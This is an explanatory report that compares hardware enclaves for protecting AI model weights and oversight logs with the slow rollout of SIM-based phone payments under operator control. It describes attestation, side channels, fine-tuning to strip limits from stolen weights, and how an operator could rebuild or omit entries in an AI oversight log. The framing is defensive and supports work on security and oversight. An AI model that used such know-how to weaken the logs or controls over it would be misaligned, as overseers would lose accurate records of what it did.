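# Hardware enclaves for AI weights and oversight logs, and what operator-controlled secure elements in phones show about dependence among business partners

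## What are secure elements and enclaves, and what is each trusted to do?

Around 2010, banks and mobile operators tried to turn phones into payment cards. They kept the card's secrets on a tamper-resistant chip, often the SIM card, and the operator held the keys to it. In most Western markets, the services spread slowly or not at all. AI developers and policy researchers now propose using hardware enclaves, protected areas inside a processor, to stop anyone copying AI models and keep reliable records of what AI systems do. The question is how far dependence among business partners delayed phone payments, and whether enclaves face the same delay.

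Secure elements and enclaves are both meant to protect a secret on a machine that someone else owns. A bank's card details sit in a customer's phone, and an AI developer's model often runs on a cloud provider's servers. The bank and the developer each want part of the machine to stay closed even to its owner.

### Roots of trust

Most security software is only as secure as the software beneath it. A password check relies on the operating system, which relies on the program that started it, and a flaw at any lower level can undo everything above. *Roots of Trust*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives this as a reason to ground security in a few highly reliable components. In phones and servers, the root of trust is a hardware component with built-in keys, and every later security check relies on it.

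*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses a computer's start-up as an example. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the next program to run; that is, it records what the bootloader consists of. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Nothing measures the read-only memory, so somebody, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it, and that makes it the root of trust.

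Buying a device does not give the buyer control of the keys inside it. A subscriber could own a phone outright but be unable to load a bank's payment program onto the SIM, because the operator had the keys. A cloud provider can switch off, sell or drill into its servers, but it is not supposed to be able to use the signing key inside a processor to vouch for software that the processor is not running. The owner controls where the machine is and whether it has power, but the keys determine which programs may enter the protected part and which statements about it an outsider can believe.

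### Secure elements

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and runs small programs. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, separate from the phone's. According to *Security of Proximity Mobile Payments* (2009), a white paper from the Smart Card Alliance, an industry association, each program gets its own portion of memory, and the chip can encrypt, decrypt and sign data without exposing the keys.

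When a customer adds a card to Apple's payment service, for example, the bank creates an account number specific to that device, encrypts it and sends it with a key for producing one-time codes. Apple stores the number in the phone's secure element but cannot decrypt it. To make a purchase, a payment program on a secure element computes a code for that transaction, and the terminal receives the code but not the key. *Mobile Phone Technology* (Crowe and Tavilla, 2012), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, explains that if a thief records the exchange and replays it, the card issuer rejects the payment because the code no longer matches what it expects.

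The chip also has to resist attacks by someone who physically has it. Manufacturers add extra metal layers, sensors that detect heat or ultraviolet light used in an attack, and circuits that make it harder to work out a key from the chip's power consumption.

Crowe and Tavilla compare three forms of secure element. A handset maker can solder the chip into the phone, which costs less than the alternatives and makes tampering hard, but the customer cannot move the chip to another handset. A SIM card moves easily between phones, and the operator can lock or wipe it over the air if the phone goes missing. US banks used microSD cards to test payments on phones that people already had. In those pilots, radio signals were weak and metal phone casings interfered with them. A card typically supported only one payment account, and anyone who got hold of the phone could remove it.

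### Enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read or alter its contents. Ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then copy it from memory. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a processor with an enclave encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a calculation needs it.

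Confidential computing is the industry's name for running work inside enclaves that can prove what they are running, usually on someone else's machines. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, gives the usual definition of an enclave in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Unauthorised parties must not be able to view or change the data in the enclave, or change its code. The consortium counts the machine's owner among the parties an enclave may have to keep out.

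*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current server of this kind. Its Intel processors place a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in encrypted memory. The software of the host, the party that runs the machines, never has the keys. Eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors, which do the AI calculations, extend the protected area, and the hardware encrypts traffic among them and between them and the Intel processors. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and measured only speed. They assumed the protection works and did not test it against an attacker.

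Which attacks an enclave should withstand depends on the definition used. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make a break-in by the machine's owner not worth the effort, and concedes that a state may weigh the effort differently. It excludes prolonged physical attacks, such as scraping open a chip and probing it with an electron microscope, and tampering at the factory when the maker installs the keys. Side channels are another weakness, since an attacker who cannot read a secret may still infer it from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. In the consortium's example, a program doubles a number for each 0 in a secret key, and doubles and then adds for each 1, so a recording of the power use reveals the key bit by bit. An enclave also cannot stop the host from switching it off.

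Makers of today's enclaves aim for less protection against physical attack than makers of SIM card chips, who assume that the attacker is holding the chip. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, judge that enclaves were not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. They propose a "secure weight module", a single-purpose device that would store an AI model and do all its calculations inside a tamper-resistant housing. The module would in effect be a secure element with a full graphics processor inside, and they estimate that it is several years from production.

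### Attestation and key release

A remote party cannot look inside an enclave, so it needs evidence from attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code is running on which genuine chip. The verifier is whoever checks that statement and decides whether it passes.

Suppose that a model owner, the company that trained an AI model, wants to run it on a cloud provider's machine with an Intel processor. In outline, following the consortium's description of the protocol and the division of roles in Birkholz and colleagues, the exchange goes like this:

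1. Intel provides the processor with a private signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The cloud provider starts an enclave. The hardware measures the code as it loads, producing a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone had changed the code.
3. The verifier, which the model owner, Intel or somebody else may run, opens a secure connection and sends a challenge, a fresh value made for this occasion.
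4. The enclave passes the challenge to the processor's root of trust, which signs the fingerprint and the challenge together.
5. The verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. It also looks for its own challenge in the answer, so that the cloud provider cannot send an old answer again.
6. The verifier reports to the model owner's key server. If the result satisfies the owner's rules, the server sends the enclave the key that decrypts the model, which until then has sat encrypted on the cloud provider's disks.

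The sixth step is key release, which means handing a decryption key to an enclave only after its attestation has passed. On a server like the one Asad and Grunseid tested, the verifier needs reports from both the Nvidia and Intel processors, so the model owner has to trust both manufacturers. Microsoft offers a commercial service built on attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a language model runs in an Intel-protected virtual machine under a published policy that names the approved versions of the model and the software around it.

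A pass shows only that this code was on this chip when the hardware signed the evidence. The code may still contain faults. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways an honest enclave can fail to get its key: the verifier rejects the evidence, the key server rejects the verifier's result, or nobody can reach the verifier. Their architecture defines roles but not which firm fills each one, and a single firm may fill several. Gekker and colleagues observe that key management in enclave systems falls to the hardware vendor by default.

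### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Their owner mainly wants hardware to keep them secret. Gekker and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. A thief gets the model without doing the research. Many of the limits on what a model will do for its users are also in the weights, and a thief can remove them with a small amount of further training. The thief then has a permanent copy without those limits, rather than the temporary lapse that a clever prompt can produce.

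An enclave would let the owner of a model's weights run them in a customer's data centre without giving them to the customer. However well the hardware hides the weights, a rival can still put many questions to the model and train another one on the answers.

An enclave for AI weights must hold far more data than the secure element in a phone. MULTOS International lists bank-card chips with 8 to 64 kilobytes of memory, and a payment credential needs only a few kilobytes. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid ran has 397 billion weights at one byte each, or roughly 400 gigabytes, about six million times the capacity of the biggest of those chips. One B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone would need three; the test used all eight. The enclave also has to run the whole model for as long as people use it, whereas a secure element computes a short code when somebody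 buys something.

In comparing the two businesses, though, what happens after a theft probably matters more than size. Apple tells its customers that a card issuer or payment network can suspend a card in a phone even when the phone is offline. This works because the issuer must still approve every payment. A thief can run stolen weights on their own machines without anyone's approval. A bank can therefore accept somewhat weaker hardware if it is quick to spot fraud and cut off the card. A model owner can't cut off stolen weights, so it has more reason to be strict about whose machines it will use.

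### Oversight logs

An oversight log is a record of what an AI system or its developer did, kept so that someone else can check it later. It might show which emails an AI agent sent, who approved them, or when a developer changed a model. A reader needs to know that nobody has altered the entries (integrity) and that none are missing (completeness). These matter more than secrecy, although the log may contain confidential material.

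Cryptography deals well with integrity. The operator can sign each entry and include in it a fingerprint of the previous entry, forming a hash chain, so that a later change to any entry breaks the links after it. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists deletion and alteration after an incident among the threats to such logs, and warns that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log. An operator who holds the signing key and every copy could rebuild the whole chain. The remedy is to give another party a checkpoint, which is a fingerprint of the log at a given moment.

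Completeness is harder to check, because an event that never entered the log leaves no broken link. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation from the chat window. The firm's mail gateway, through which all external email must pass, recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. If the server's records are complete, this one email refutes the firm's claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's record with a permission. The agent's log alone could not show whether the claim is true, however well signed, and Zhao proves under stated assumptions that such a claim cannot be supported without independent coverage of this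 sort.

*AI Identity* (2026) ranks the enclave as the most powerful tool for audit logging and attestation. An enclave can hold the signing key where the operator cannot use it, and can attest that the approved logging program is running. Protection is less certain if the host restores an older copy of the log, which drops the latest entries. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats such rollback as a grey area where protection varies by chip. And if the operator's software chooses what to send to the enclave, the log can be incomplete and still have valid signatures. An enclave can show that a log is complete only if every relevant action must pass through it, as with the mail gateway in Zhao's example.

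## How did operator control of the chip make a payment service depend on so many firms?

A bank that issues a plastic card controls the chip on it. It may hire a specialist to make the cards and load customers' details, but the specialist works for the bank. When banks tried to put the same card on a SIM, the chip belonged to the mobile operator. A bank could keep its keys secret from the operator, but it needed the operator's permission to put them on the SIM and the operator's cooperation for as long as the customer used the card.

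### Putting one card on one SIM

EPC and GSMA's *Trusted Service Manager Service Management Requirements and Specifications* (2010) sets out the procedure in detail. EPC is the European Payments Council, through which Europe's banks coordinate on payments, and GSMA is the mobile operators' trade association. They left most commercial terms, including prices, to individual banks and operators. Suppose one customer wants one bank's card on one operator's SIM.

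The bank and the operator first sign a contract, directly or through a broker. It covers the business terms, the quality of service and what happens to the card if the operator suspends the phone line. No keys change hands yet. Either firm can refuse, but the operator's refusal is final for this customer, because no other operator can open the customer's SIM. That makes the operator a gatekeeper, a firm whose refusal alone can stop a deployment.

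Next, the operator must get the SIM certified and the bank must get its payment program certified, so each presumably pays for its own certification. Independent evaluators test both, and the bank has to write the program to the rules of a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The evaluators or the card network can therefore delay a launch. The program must also pass the operator's own checks, which are meant to ensure that it does not disrupt the phone service or other programs on the SIM. In January 2010, when EPC and GSMA published their specification, the industry was still working out how to certify SIMs for this use.

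The bank then asks the operator whether the customer can have the card. The operator checks that its contract with the bank and the customer's subscription are both valid. It also checks that the SIM has enough free memory and a current certificate, and that the phone has near field communication (NFC), the short-range radio that connects a phone to a payment terminal. Only the operator has a complete map of the SIM's memory. If the operator declines, it gives the bank a reason, as far as privacy law allows, and the bank goes no further.

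If the operator approves, the bank needs a security domain, a separate area on the chip with its own keys. The term comes from GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes specifications for managing programs on secure chips. A secure element has one set of master keys, and in SecureIDNews' *Battle continues with consumers at mercy of mobile operators* (2012), Jeff Miles of the chip maker NXP compares whoever controls them to a landlord. On a SIM, the operator controls them. It can create the bank's domain itself or have it created by the SIM's manufacturer or a trusted service manager, an intermediary that loads and manages banks' programs. Giesecke & Devrient, a German SIM maker, sold SIMs with secure "containers" that operators could open to other companies for a fee, according to Finextra's *Giesecke & Devrient ship multi-application NFC SIM cards*.

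The bank still has to get the keys to its domain without the operator learning them. EPC and GSMA give this job to a "controlling authority", a third party such as the SIM's manufacturer, which protects the new domain with temporary keys. Once the bank has a contract with the operator, the controlling authority gives the bank the temporary keys. The bank uses them to enter the domain and replaces them with its own keys, which the operator never sees. Until then, the bank has to trust the controlling authority not to leak the temporary keys.

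From then on, the bank can put confidential data in its domain without showing it to the operator. But the operator or a trusted service manager, depending on the arrangement, can still block or delete the domain.

The bank can now load its program over the air, meaning through the operator's mobile network. It usually hires a trusted service manager for this. How much the intermediary can do alone depends on which of three modes the operator has chosen:

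- In simple mode, the bank sends its program to the operator, which loads it onto the SIM.
- In delegated mode, the trusted service manager loads the program but needs the operator's authorisation for every operation.
- In authorised mode, the operator hands over part of the SIM, and the trusted service manager runs that part without asking each time.

An operator needs to support only one of these, so a bank that wants to reach the customers of three operators may have to work in three different ways. After loading the program, the bank or its intermediary adds the customer's account number, the expiry date and the keys the card will use to make payments.

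Activation follows the same division of control. In simple mode, the bank asks the operator to activate the card. In the other two modes, the bank can activate it once the operator has granted the rights. The bank also installs an app on the phone for seeing and managing the card. Customers with cards from several banks choose among them in a menu that the operator typically provides, so another company designs the screen where the bank's logo appears.

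### Changing phone, operator or bank

EPC and GSMA list 27 processes in the life of a payment card on a SIM, and only seven of them come before the customer starts using the card. Many of the others need the bank and the operator to keep each other informed.

A customer who buys a new phone can move the SIM across, and the bank usually only has to reinstall its app. The customer calls the operator if the new phone doesn't work with the SIM, or the bank if the phone works but doesn't recognise the payment program.

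Changing operator is harder. The new operator issues a new SIM, so the bank has to repeat the eligibility check, set up a new security domain and keys, and load its program again. If the bank has no contract with the new operator, the customer loses the card, even though their relationship with the bank hasn't changed. A customer who changes bank keeps the SIM, but the new bank has to load its own program and also needs a contract with the operator.

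The bank normally deletes its program over the air, although in simple mode it has to ask the operator to delete it. The bank must end the payment service when the operator reports that the customer's mobile subscription has ended. The end of the bank's contract with the operator is also a reason to delete the program. An operator that had accepted a bank could therefore still threaten to remove its program later, when thousands of customers might be using the card.

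The two firms also have to coordinate when someone steals a phone. The operator wants to cut off the line quickly, but the bank needs the line to block its program on the chip. EPC and GSMA therefore require the operator to tell the bank first and wait for an agreed time before cutting the connection. The bank can reject payments that need its approval, but only a block on the chip would stop offline payments, which go through without it.

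### SIM or embedded chip

This dependence followed from putting the secure element on the SIM. Standards bodies were also considering embedded chips, memory cards and software, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Standard for secure mobile phone payments is on the way*. In 2007, more than twenty operators, including Vodafone, Orange and China Mobile, agreed on a common position through their association, the GSMA. The GSMA published their business requirements in February and then a technical paper on connecting the SIM to the phone's NFC chip. The paper recommended the SIM as the secure element.

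The operators had commercial reasons for this. *The Magic Touch* (Sahota, 2012) calls the SIM their "ace card" in a business that several industries wanted to lead. A Frost & Sullivan analyst told Sahota that banks had not been interested before because they would have to share their payment revenue with operators. Operators also hoped to keep subscribers for longer. Dave Birch, a payments consultant, pointed out in 2009 that banks did not want this, because their customers used every operator. A bank would not tie itself to one operator unless that operator paid heavily.

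A SIM is of little use for contactless payment unless it can reach the phone's NFC radio. In October 2007 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) approved a standard for this connection, the single wire protocol. According to ETSI's *SCP Activity Report 2007*, the protocol uses the last free electrical contact on the SIM to connect it to the NFC chip, so a payment program on the SIM can communicate with a terminal "without involving the mobile phone". The operator's SIM no longer had to go through the phone's own software to reach the shop's terminal, which gave the handset maker less control over the payment.

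By late 2007, 35 operators with 1.3 billion customers were taking part in the association's payment programme, according to GSMA's *Major step towards a global interoperable mobile payments system*. But they could not build the phones, and the single wire protocol worked only if handset makers connected that contact to an NFC chip. GSMA's board called on handset makers to do this in commercial phones from mid-2009. GSMA's *Operators To Define Requirements For NFC Handsets* reports that 44 operators supported the programme by the time they began to draw up joint requirements for handset makers.

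Handset makers had little reason to hurry to add NFC. A consultant told Sahota that they were already sharing profits with the companies that made phone operating systems, and that subsidising NFC was not a priority. If the secure element was on the SIM, they would also pay for the NFC radio while the operator collected the rent. If they soldered a secure element into the phone instead, they would hold the master keys. Miles told SecureIDNews that an embedded chip was the easiest to implement and could perform better. NXP sold such chips, so it had an interest in saying so. Juan Lazcano of Gemalto, which made SIMs, said that operators cared more about an element that customers could move from phone to phone.

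Embedded chips appealed to banks because they might let banks offer phone payments without involving operators. In *The Changing Role of the Trusted Service Manager*, Lucas describes a deal that would allow this by preloading Visa's payment program on embedded chips in some Samsung phones. Visa and Samsung could attempt this because of their size. A consultant told Lucas that Samsung was the only Android phone maker with the scale and clout to do it.

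Both industries were divided, however. Nokia joined the operators' programme, and Europe's banks, through EPC, agreed with GSMA to use the SIM. Other banks did not want to commit to the SIM. NFC Times' *Banking Group Spells Out Alternatives SIMs M-Payment Applications* describes a report in which the banking association Mobey Forum compared the SIM with memory cards, contactless stickers and embedded chips. The forum's director said banks now had "several real options".

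With an embedded chip, the handset maker would have controlled access instead of the operator. The bank would have had to load the card again when a customer bought a new phone, rather than when the customer changed operator. Operators and handset makers each favoured the chip that made it harder for their own customers to leave.

US operators could also interfere with services that did not use their SIMs, because they sold the phones. SecureIDNews reported in 2012 that AT&T had disabled NFC on the Samsung Galaxy S III, and that Verizon had done the same before switching it back on. Industry insiders suggested that the two companies, which were building their own payment service, did not want customers using Google's.

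### The trusted service manager

A bank and an operator that wanted to work together still had to connect their systems. This was manageable for one bank and one operator. In Singapore, Birch notes, Citibank and the operator M1 used Gemalto, which prepared the customers' card data and put it on their phones. But a national market might have several operators and dozens of banks. The GSMA proposed the trusted service manager to reach that scale.

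Lucas explains that operators were happy to rent out space on the SIM but did not want the liability of handling card data or the trouble of dealing with many banks. Only a handful of the largest banks could build the connections themselves. A neutral company could do the work for everyone, and Gemalto, Giesecke & Devrient, Oberthur and First Data were all suitable. They already loaded customers' data onto plastic cards, so they had secure facilities and much of the equipment. According to Birch, Japan and South Korea had no such intermediary because everything went through the operator.

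It was hard to arrange for a neutral trusted service manager. When people speculated that Visa and MasterCard might take the role, an analyst asked Lucas whether they would stay neutral or promote their own agenda. Operators could also do the job, but Birch found many unenthusiastic. They would have had to pay for the facilities and meet the security rules. If an operator outsourced the work to Giesecke & Devrient, that company would in practice become the trusted service manager.

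EPC and GSMA wanted every bank and operator to be free to choose its own intermediary. This protected them from a monopoly but gave them another thing to agree on, because if either side chose an intermediary to handle the commercial contracts, the other had to accept it. When a bank and an operator chose different companies, those companies had to connect to each other.

Lucas reports that the service almost always involved two intermediaries, called trusted service managers, one for the bank and one for the operator. The operator's intermediary created security domains, changed encryption keys and managed the chip's memory. The bank's intermediary connected to as many operators' intermediaries as it could. Some banks and operators preferred to share one intermediary so that fewer companies would handle card data. One consultant told Lucas that each new party was "one more player that has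 to be carefully managed".

The two intermediaries also had to understand each other's instructions. GlobalPlatform released a standard language for those instructions only in April 2011, according to Finextra's *GlobalPlatform issues trusted service specs for NFC* (2011). EPC and GSMA had published their specification more than a year earlier.

### Counting the links

One reason to use an intermediary is that it reduces the number of connections. In a country with 3 operators and 6 banks, connecting every bank directly to every operator takes 3 × 6 = 18 links, while connecting them all to one shared hub takes 3 + 6 = 9. With 10 operators and 100 banks, the numbers would be 1,000 and 110, so the hub saves more links as the market grows.

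The saving depends on everyone using the same hub. Suppose instead that the 3 operators use *p* intermediaries in total, the 6 banks use *q*, and every intermediary on one side connects to every one on the other. Each operator and bank needs a link to its own intermediary, and the intermediaries need *p* × *q* links to each other, for a total of 9 + *pq*.

| Arrangement | Links needed | Firms handling one card |
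|---|---|---|
| Every bank connects to every operator | 18 | 2 |
| Everyone shares one hub | 9 | 3 |
| One intermediary for all operators, one for all banks | 10 | 4 |
| Two for the operators, three for the banks | 15 | 4 |
| Three for the operators, three for the banks | 18 | 4 |
| Every operator and every bank hires its own | 27 | 4 |

With three intermediaries on each side, the country needs as many links as it would with none. If every firm hires its own intermediary, the country needs 50% more. The real number could be lower, because a company such as First Data worked for both sides and would not need a link to itself.

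The number of links reflects the work involved, but not how many companies can hold up a card. The shared hub halves the work compared with direct connections, but it adds a third firm to every card, and if it fails or raises its prices, all 18 pairings of bank and operator are affected. A bank can replace its own intermediary, but it can't replace an operator and still reach that operator's customers, so the operator can still block a card under every arrangement in the table.

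A hub may leave the number of contracts unchanged. In what EPC and GSMA call the three-party model, the trusted service manager does only the technical work, and every bank still signs a contract with every operator. The example would then have 9 technical links and 18 contracts. The number of contracts falls to 9 only if the hub also acts as a broker, buying access from the operators and reselling it to the banks, and if all the banks and operators accept it in that role.

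French mobile operators eventually tried a shared hub. Orange had been using Gemalto, while SFR and Bouygues Telecom used Oberthur. Shortly before Apple launched its payment service in France, the operators' NFC association hired Oberthur to manage the SIMs of all three, according to NFC Times' *Apple Pay Launch Looms French Telcos Continue Push SIM-Based NFC TSM Hub*. If six banks had each used their own intermediary, the change would have cut the links between intermediaries from 12 to 6.

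### What access to the SIM cost

Banks and operators rarely published what they paid each other. One figure comes from the United States, where Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile owned a joint payment service called Isis, later renamed Softcard. Isis was asking card issuers for about $5 a year, according to unnamed sources in PaymentsJournal's *Isis Fees Give Issuers Pause*, and the issuers balked. The fee was presumably for each card or customer, since $5 in total would be trivial for a bank. If a bank earned 1% on each purchase, a customer would have to spend $500 a year with the phone to cover the fee.

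That fee covered only payments and related services. A transit company or an employer that wanted to put a ticket or a door key on the SIM would have had to deal with and pay each operator separately. Verizon and AT&T, which had worked together on payments, were each preparing to hire their own trusted service managers for these other uses.

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness whose company stored payment cards on SIMs gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a milder account. The witness compared the company to a mailman whom issuers pay to deliver plastic cards, and described its own charges for delivery, storage and support as "fairly incidental fees".

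Trusted service managers charged recurring fees on top of the SIM rent. These fees earned them most of their money, Lucas reports, and Giesecke & Devrient charged monthly for managing the security of cards on the chip. According to NFC Times' *Although Banks are Looking Keenly at HCE, NFC SIM Not Dead Yet*, Visa and MasterCard were willing to subsidise both the rent and the service managers' fees in some countries, including parts of Central Europe.

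Operators came to see the costs as a threat once banks could expect to use host card emulation, which needs no secure element in the phone. NFC Times' *With HCE Threat Looming, Telcos and Their Trade Group Seek to Cut* reports that operators were lowering or dropping SIM rents. At least some large operators also wanted banks and other service providers to pay 25% less for trusted service managers at first, and eventually 75% less. A bank still needed 12 months or more to launch a new payment program on SIMs, and the operators were trying to shorten that too.

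## Did dependence among partners cause the slow adoption?

An operator that held the keys to a SIM could keep a bank's card off it, but that may not be why so few people in Western countries paid by phone. Shops also needed new terminals, and customers needed new phones, though many already had a card that worked. There is good evidence that banks and operators delayed each other's launches, at least until 2009, but much less evidence that customers would have adopted phone payments quickly if the two industries had agreed.

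### Whose customer, and whose security?

Ozcan and Santos (2010), in *The Market That Never Was*, followed the negotiations as they happened. Between June 2006 and December 2009 they did more than 65 interviews, mostly with executives at the firms involved but also with analysts, reporters and trade association members. They went to industry conferences on three continents and compared what happened in different countries. They published a later version in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2015.

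Banks and operators disagreed about who would control the relationship with customers, whom each was used to dealing with directly. Operators saw a chance to become payment providers themselves, with banks in the background, while banks wanted customers to think of the service as Citibank's rather than Verizon's. The choice of where to put the chip caused so much trouble because it largely settled this question. A consultant explained that, besides bringing in revenue, cards kept customers loyal and helped banks sell them other products. One bank executive complained that operators would not let banks put their brands on the phone's main screen, for fear that it would "look like a Nascar". After the operators' association recommended the SIM in February 2007, many banks concluded that operators would never compromise.

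Banks and operators also disagreed about who would handle security. The banks used security modules certified to a higher level than the operators' SIMs, and the operators resisted having to match it. Interviewees from outside banking thought the banks' objection was partly emotional, since banks disliked putting their programs under another company's control. Both sides welcomed the proposal for a neutral trusted service manager but could not agree on who should do the job. They discussed a single firm, then a group of firms, and were still discussing it when the interviews ended.

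A neutral company could not solve this problem just by offering its services. Payter, a Dutch start-up founded in 2007, tried to be the third party that banks and operators said they wanted. It took part in a 1,400-user trial that ended in December 2008, but could not get the larger firms to commit to a commercial service. It closed in November 2009.

The disagreement also delayed investment by firms that had no part in it. Handset makers would not mass-produce NFC phones until the banks and operators agreed on a business model, and large retailers put off buying terminals. In 2009, an executive at Visa Europe called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because operators would not order phones until they saw a market and handset makers would not build phones without orders. The abstract of the published version of *The Market That Never Was* calls it a "vicious cycle" in which firms keep deferring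 investment.

Banks and operators kept investing in payments, however. Wells Fargo issued a contactless plastic card in 2007, and many American banks followed. Verizon launched payments by text message the same year. Interviewees agreed that these services were worse for customers than paying with an NFC phone, but a bank could issue a plastic card without an operator, and an operator could bill for a text message without a bank. This is probably the best evidence in the study that dependence mattered, because the firms had money to spend and chose products they could offer without each other.

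The interviews are limited evidence of what caused the slow adoption. Many interviewees were parties to the dispute and had reason to blame the other side. Ozcan and Santos acknowledge that they studied only one emerging market. They also treat customer demand as proven, citing a Juniper report that over 90% of customers and 80% of merchants in trials were content with the service. But customers who liked a trial might not buy a new phone to keep using the service, and merchants who liked it might not pay for terminals in every shop.

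Warwick Business School's press article about the study, *Squabbling egos delayed Apple Pay tech for 15 years*, makes a much stronger claim. It appeared when Apple launched its payment service in the US in October 2014, so the fifteen years go back to 1999, when a Japanese operator introduced payments by text message. But Ozcan and Santos themselves say NFC was not fully ready for commercial use until about 2004, so corporate disputes could have delayed NFC payments by at most about ten years.

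### The Dutch consortium

In the Netherlands, the largest banks and mobile operators did agree to work together. In 2009, ABN Amro, ING and Rabobank joined with KPN, T-Mobile and Vodafone to develop a trusted service manager that all six would share, known as TRAVIK or Sixpack. According to NFC Times, the companies thought that with a combined 80% or 90% of their markets they could reach nearly every Dutch subscriber and bank customer. The shared manager was close to the single shared hub that needs the fewest links.

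Finextra's *Dutch banks and telcos push NFC m-payments back to 2013* reports that the partners signed a letter of intent in September 2010 and planned to launch by the end of 2012. They gave up in July 2012 without launching anything.

The partners said publicly that their plans had proved "too costly and too long" to carry out and that market developments had removed the need for a joint business, according to Finextra's *Dutch banks and telcos disband mobile wallet joint venture*. T-Mobile had already left. SecureIDNews' *Dutch banks and operators nix NFC joint venture* (2012) attributes its departure to the country's lack of NFC infrastructure and a low expected return, neither of which has much to do with control of the SIM. It also reports that Bell ID, a payment software supplier, thought the country no longer needed to build its own trusted service manager because other companies were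 now selling such products.

Competition law was another worry, because the market shares that made the consortium useful also made a review by the European Commission likely. The partners moved their launch to 2013 to seek approval, and waited to see how the Commission would treat a similar venture by British operators. Wim Westerhof, who directed the project at Rabobank, said the legal and competition issues were "far more complex" than the partners had expected, according to FierceWireless' *KPN, Vodafone and Dutch banks abandon M-wallet JV*. NFC Times also lists doubts about approval among the reasons for the break-up. The Commission cleared the British venture less than two months after the break-up, but the Dutch partners did not revive theirs, so approval was probably not the only obstacle.

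De Reuver and colleagues (2015), in *Collective action for mobile payment platforms*, interviewed people in all the participating organisations and some outside them. They found that the partners had different aims and came into conflict, and that nobody had enough authority to lead. The banks mainly wanted to reduce cash transactions and prepare for new competitors. These findings fit the account of two industries that could not agree. But De Reuver and colleagues also give a "lack of dependencies" as a cause of the break-up, meaning that the partners needed each other too little.

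This fits poorly with the claim that dependence caused the delay. One explanation, from theories of collective action, is that firms put up with the difficulties of working together when they cannot get what they want alone. *Overcoming Blockages to Collective Innovation in Digital Infrastructures* (Rukanova, Reuver and colleagues, 2017) followed the Dutch companies until 2016 and applied this idea to the SIM. When the consortium began, the SIM was the only technical way to securely identify a customer paying by phone. Later, handset makers and software companies began to offer alternatives, so the banks had less reason to compromise with the operators.

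The partners' later actions support this. The three banks ran a trial in Leiden with KPN as a subcontractor rather than an equal partner. Each bank then looked for its own partners, and Rabobank worked with Samsung. Vodafone joined an international project with Visa. Rukanova and colleagues suggest that the original partners might have tried harder to settle their conflicts if no alternative had appeared, but add that "we will never know".

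The timing complicates their explanation, because the alternatives were not ready when the consortium broke up. In September 2012 the European Commission still considered payments from card details stored in the cloud less secure or too slow for shops. Visa and MasterCard did not announce their support for host card emulation until 2014. So the banks gave up a joint project partly for technology they expected to have later. A partner can lose its power over a project years before anyone can do without it, and customers may have no service in the meantime.

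Dependence therefore brought the six Dutch companies together, but also gave each side something to disagree about. The interviews suggest that conflicting aims and weak leadership contributed at least as much as dependence to their failure to agree in the three years they had.

### Verizon, Google Wallet and Isis

In the US, an operator blocked a service that did not use its SIM. Google's payment app, Google Wallet, used a secure chip in the phone. In December 2011, Verizon asked Google to leave the app off the Samsung Galaxy Nexus, a new phone Verizon was about to sell. *Verizon Wireless nixes Google Wallet in new phone* (Svensson, 2011) reports that Google confirmed the request.

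Verizon said it was waiting to allow Google Wallet until it could offer "the best security and user experience". Its spokesman argued that it did not block applications in general, but that Google Wallet was different because it used the phone's security chip. Verizon also had a commercial reason to keep the app out, because it part-owned Isis, which was preparing a competing service. Sprint, which had no share in Isis, sold a phone that worked with Google Wallet. Sprint evidently did not consider the security concern a reason to refuse the app, though this doesn't prove that Verizon's concern was false.

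Barbara van Schewick, a law professor at Stanford, complained to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, about Verizon blocking Google Wallet. A licence for radio spectrum that Verizon used for its 4G network generally prohibited it from restricting its customers' choice of applications. Van Schewick argued that the blocking appeared to break this condition, and that Verizon was using its network to disadvantage a competitor.

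Svensson writes that US operators could in effect veto features on the phones they sold, and that Apple escaped this because its phone was so popular. Google tried to avoid the operators by selling its first Nexus phone directly to customers, but sales were weak. Operators lost control of the keys when the secure element moved off the SIM, but they still controlled the shops where most people got their phones.

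At the end of 2011, though, Google Wallet worked on only one phone, and customers could load only a Citibank MasterCard or a prepaid card from Google. Even on Sprint, which allowed the service, most customers would have needed a new phone and a new card. Verizon clearly kept the service from some people who might have used it, but there is no reason to think there were many such people in 2011.

Isis better shows what the operators could do with their own service. They announced it in 2010, launched it in late 2012 after delays noted in a payments bulletin by the law firm Hogan Lovells (2012), and closed it in 2015. The three operators had agreed among themselves, controlled the SIMs and sold the phones. They still needed banks, which had balked at the fee, as well as shops with terminals and customers who wanted to pay this way. The failure of Isis shows that control of the chip was not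 enough to create a market, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the lack of banks, shops or customers mattered most.

### What the European Commission concluded

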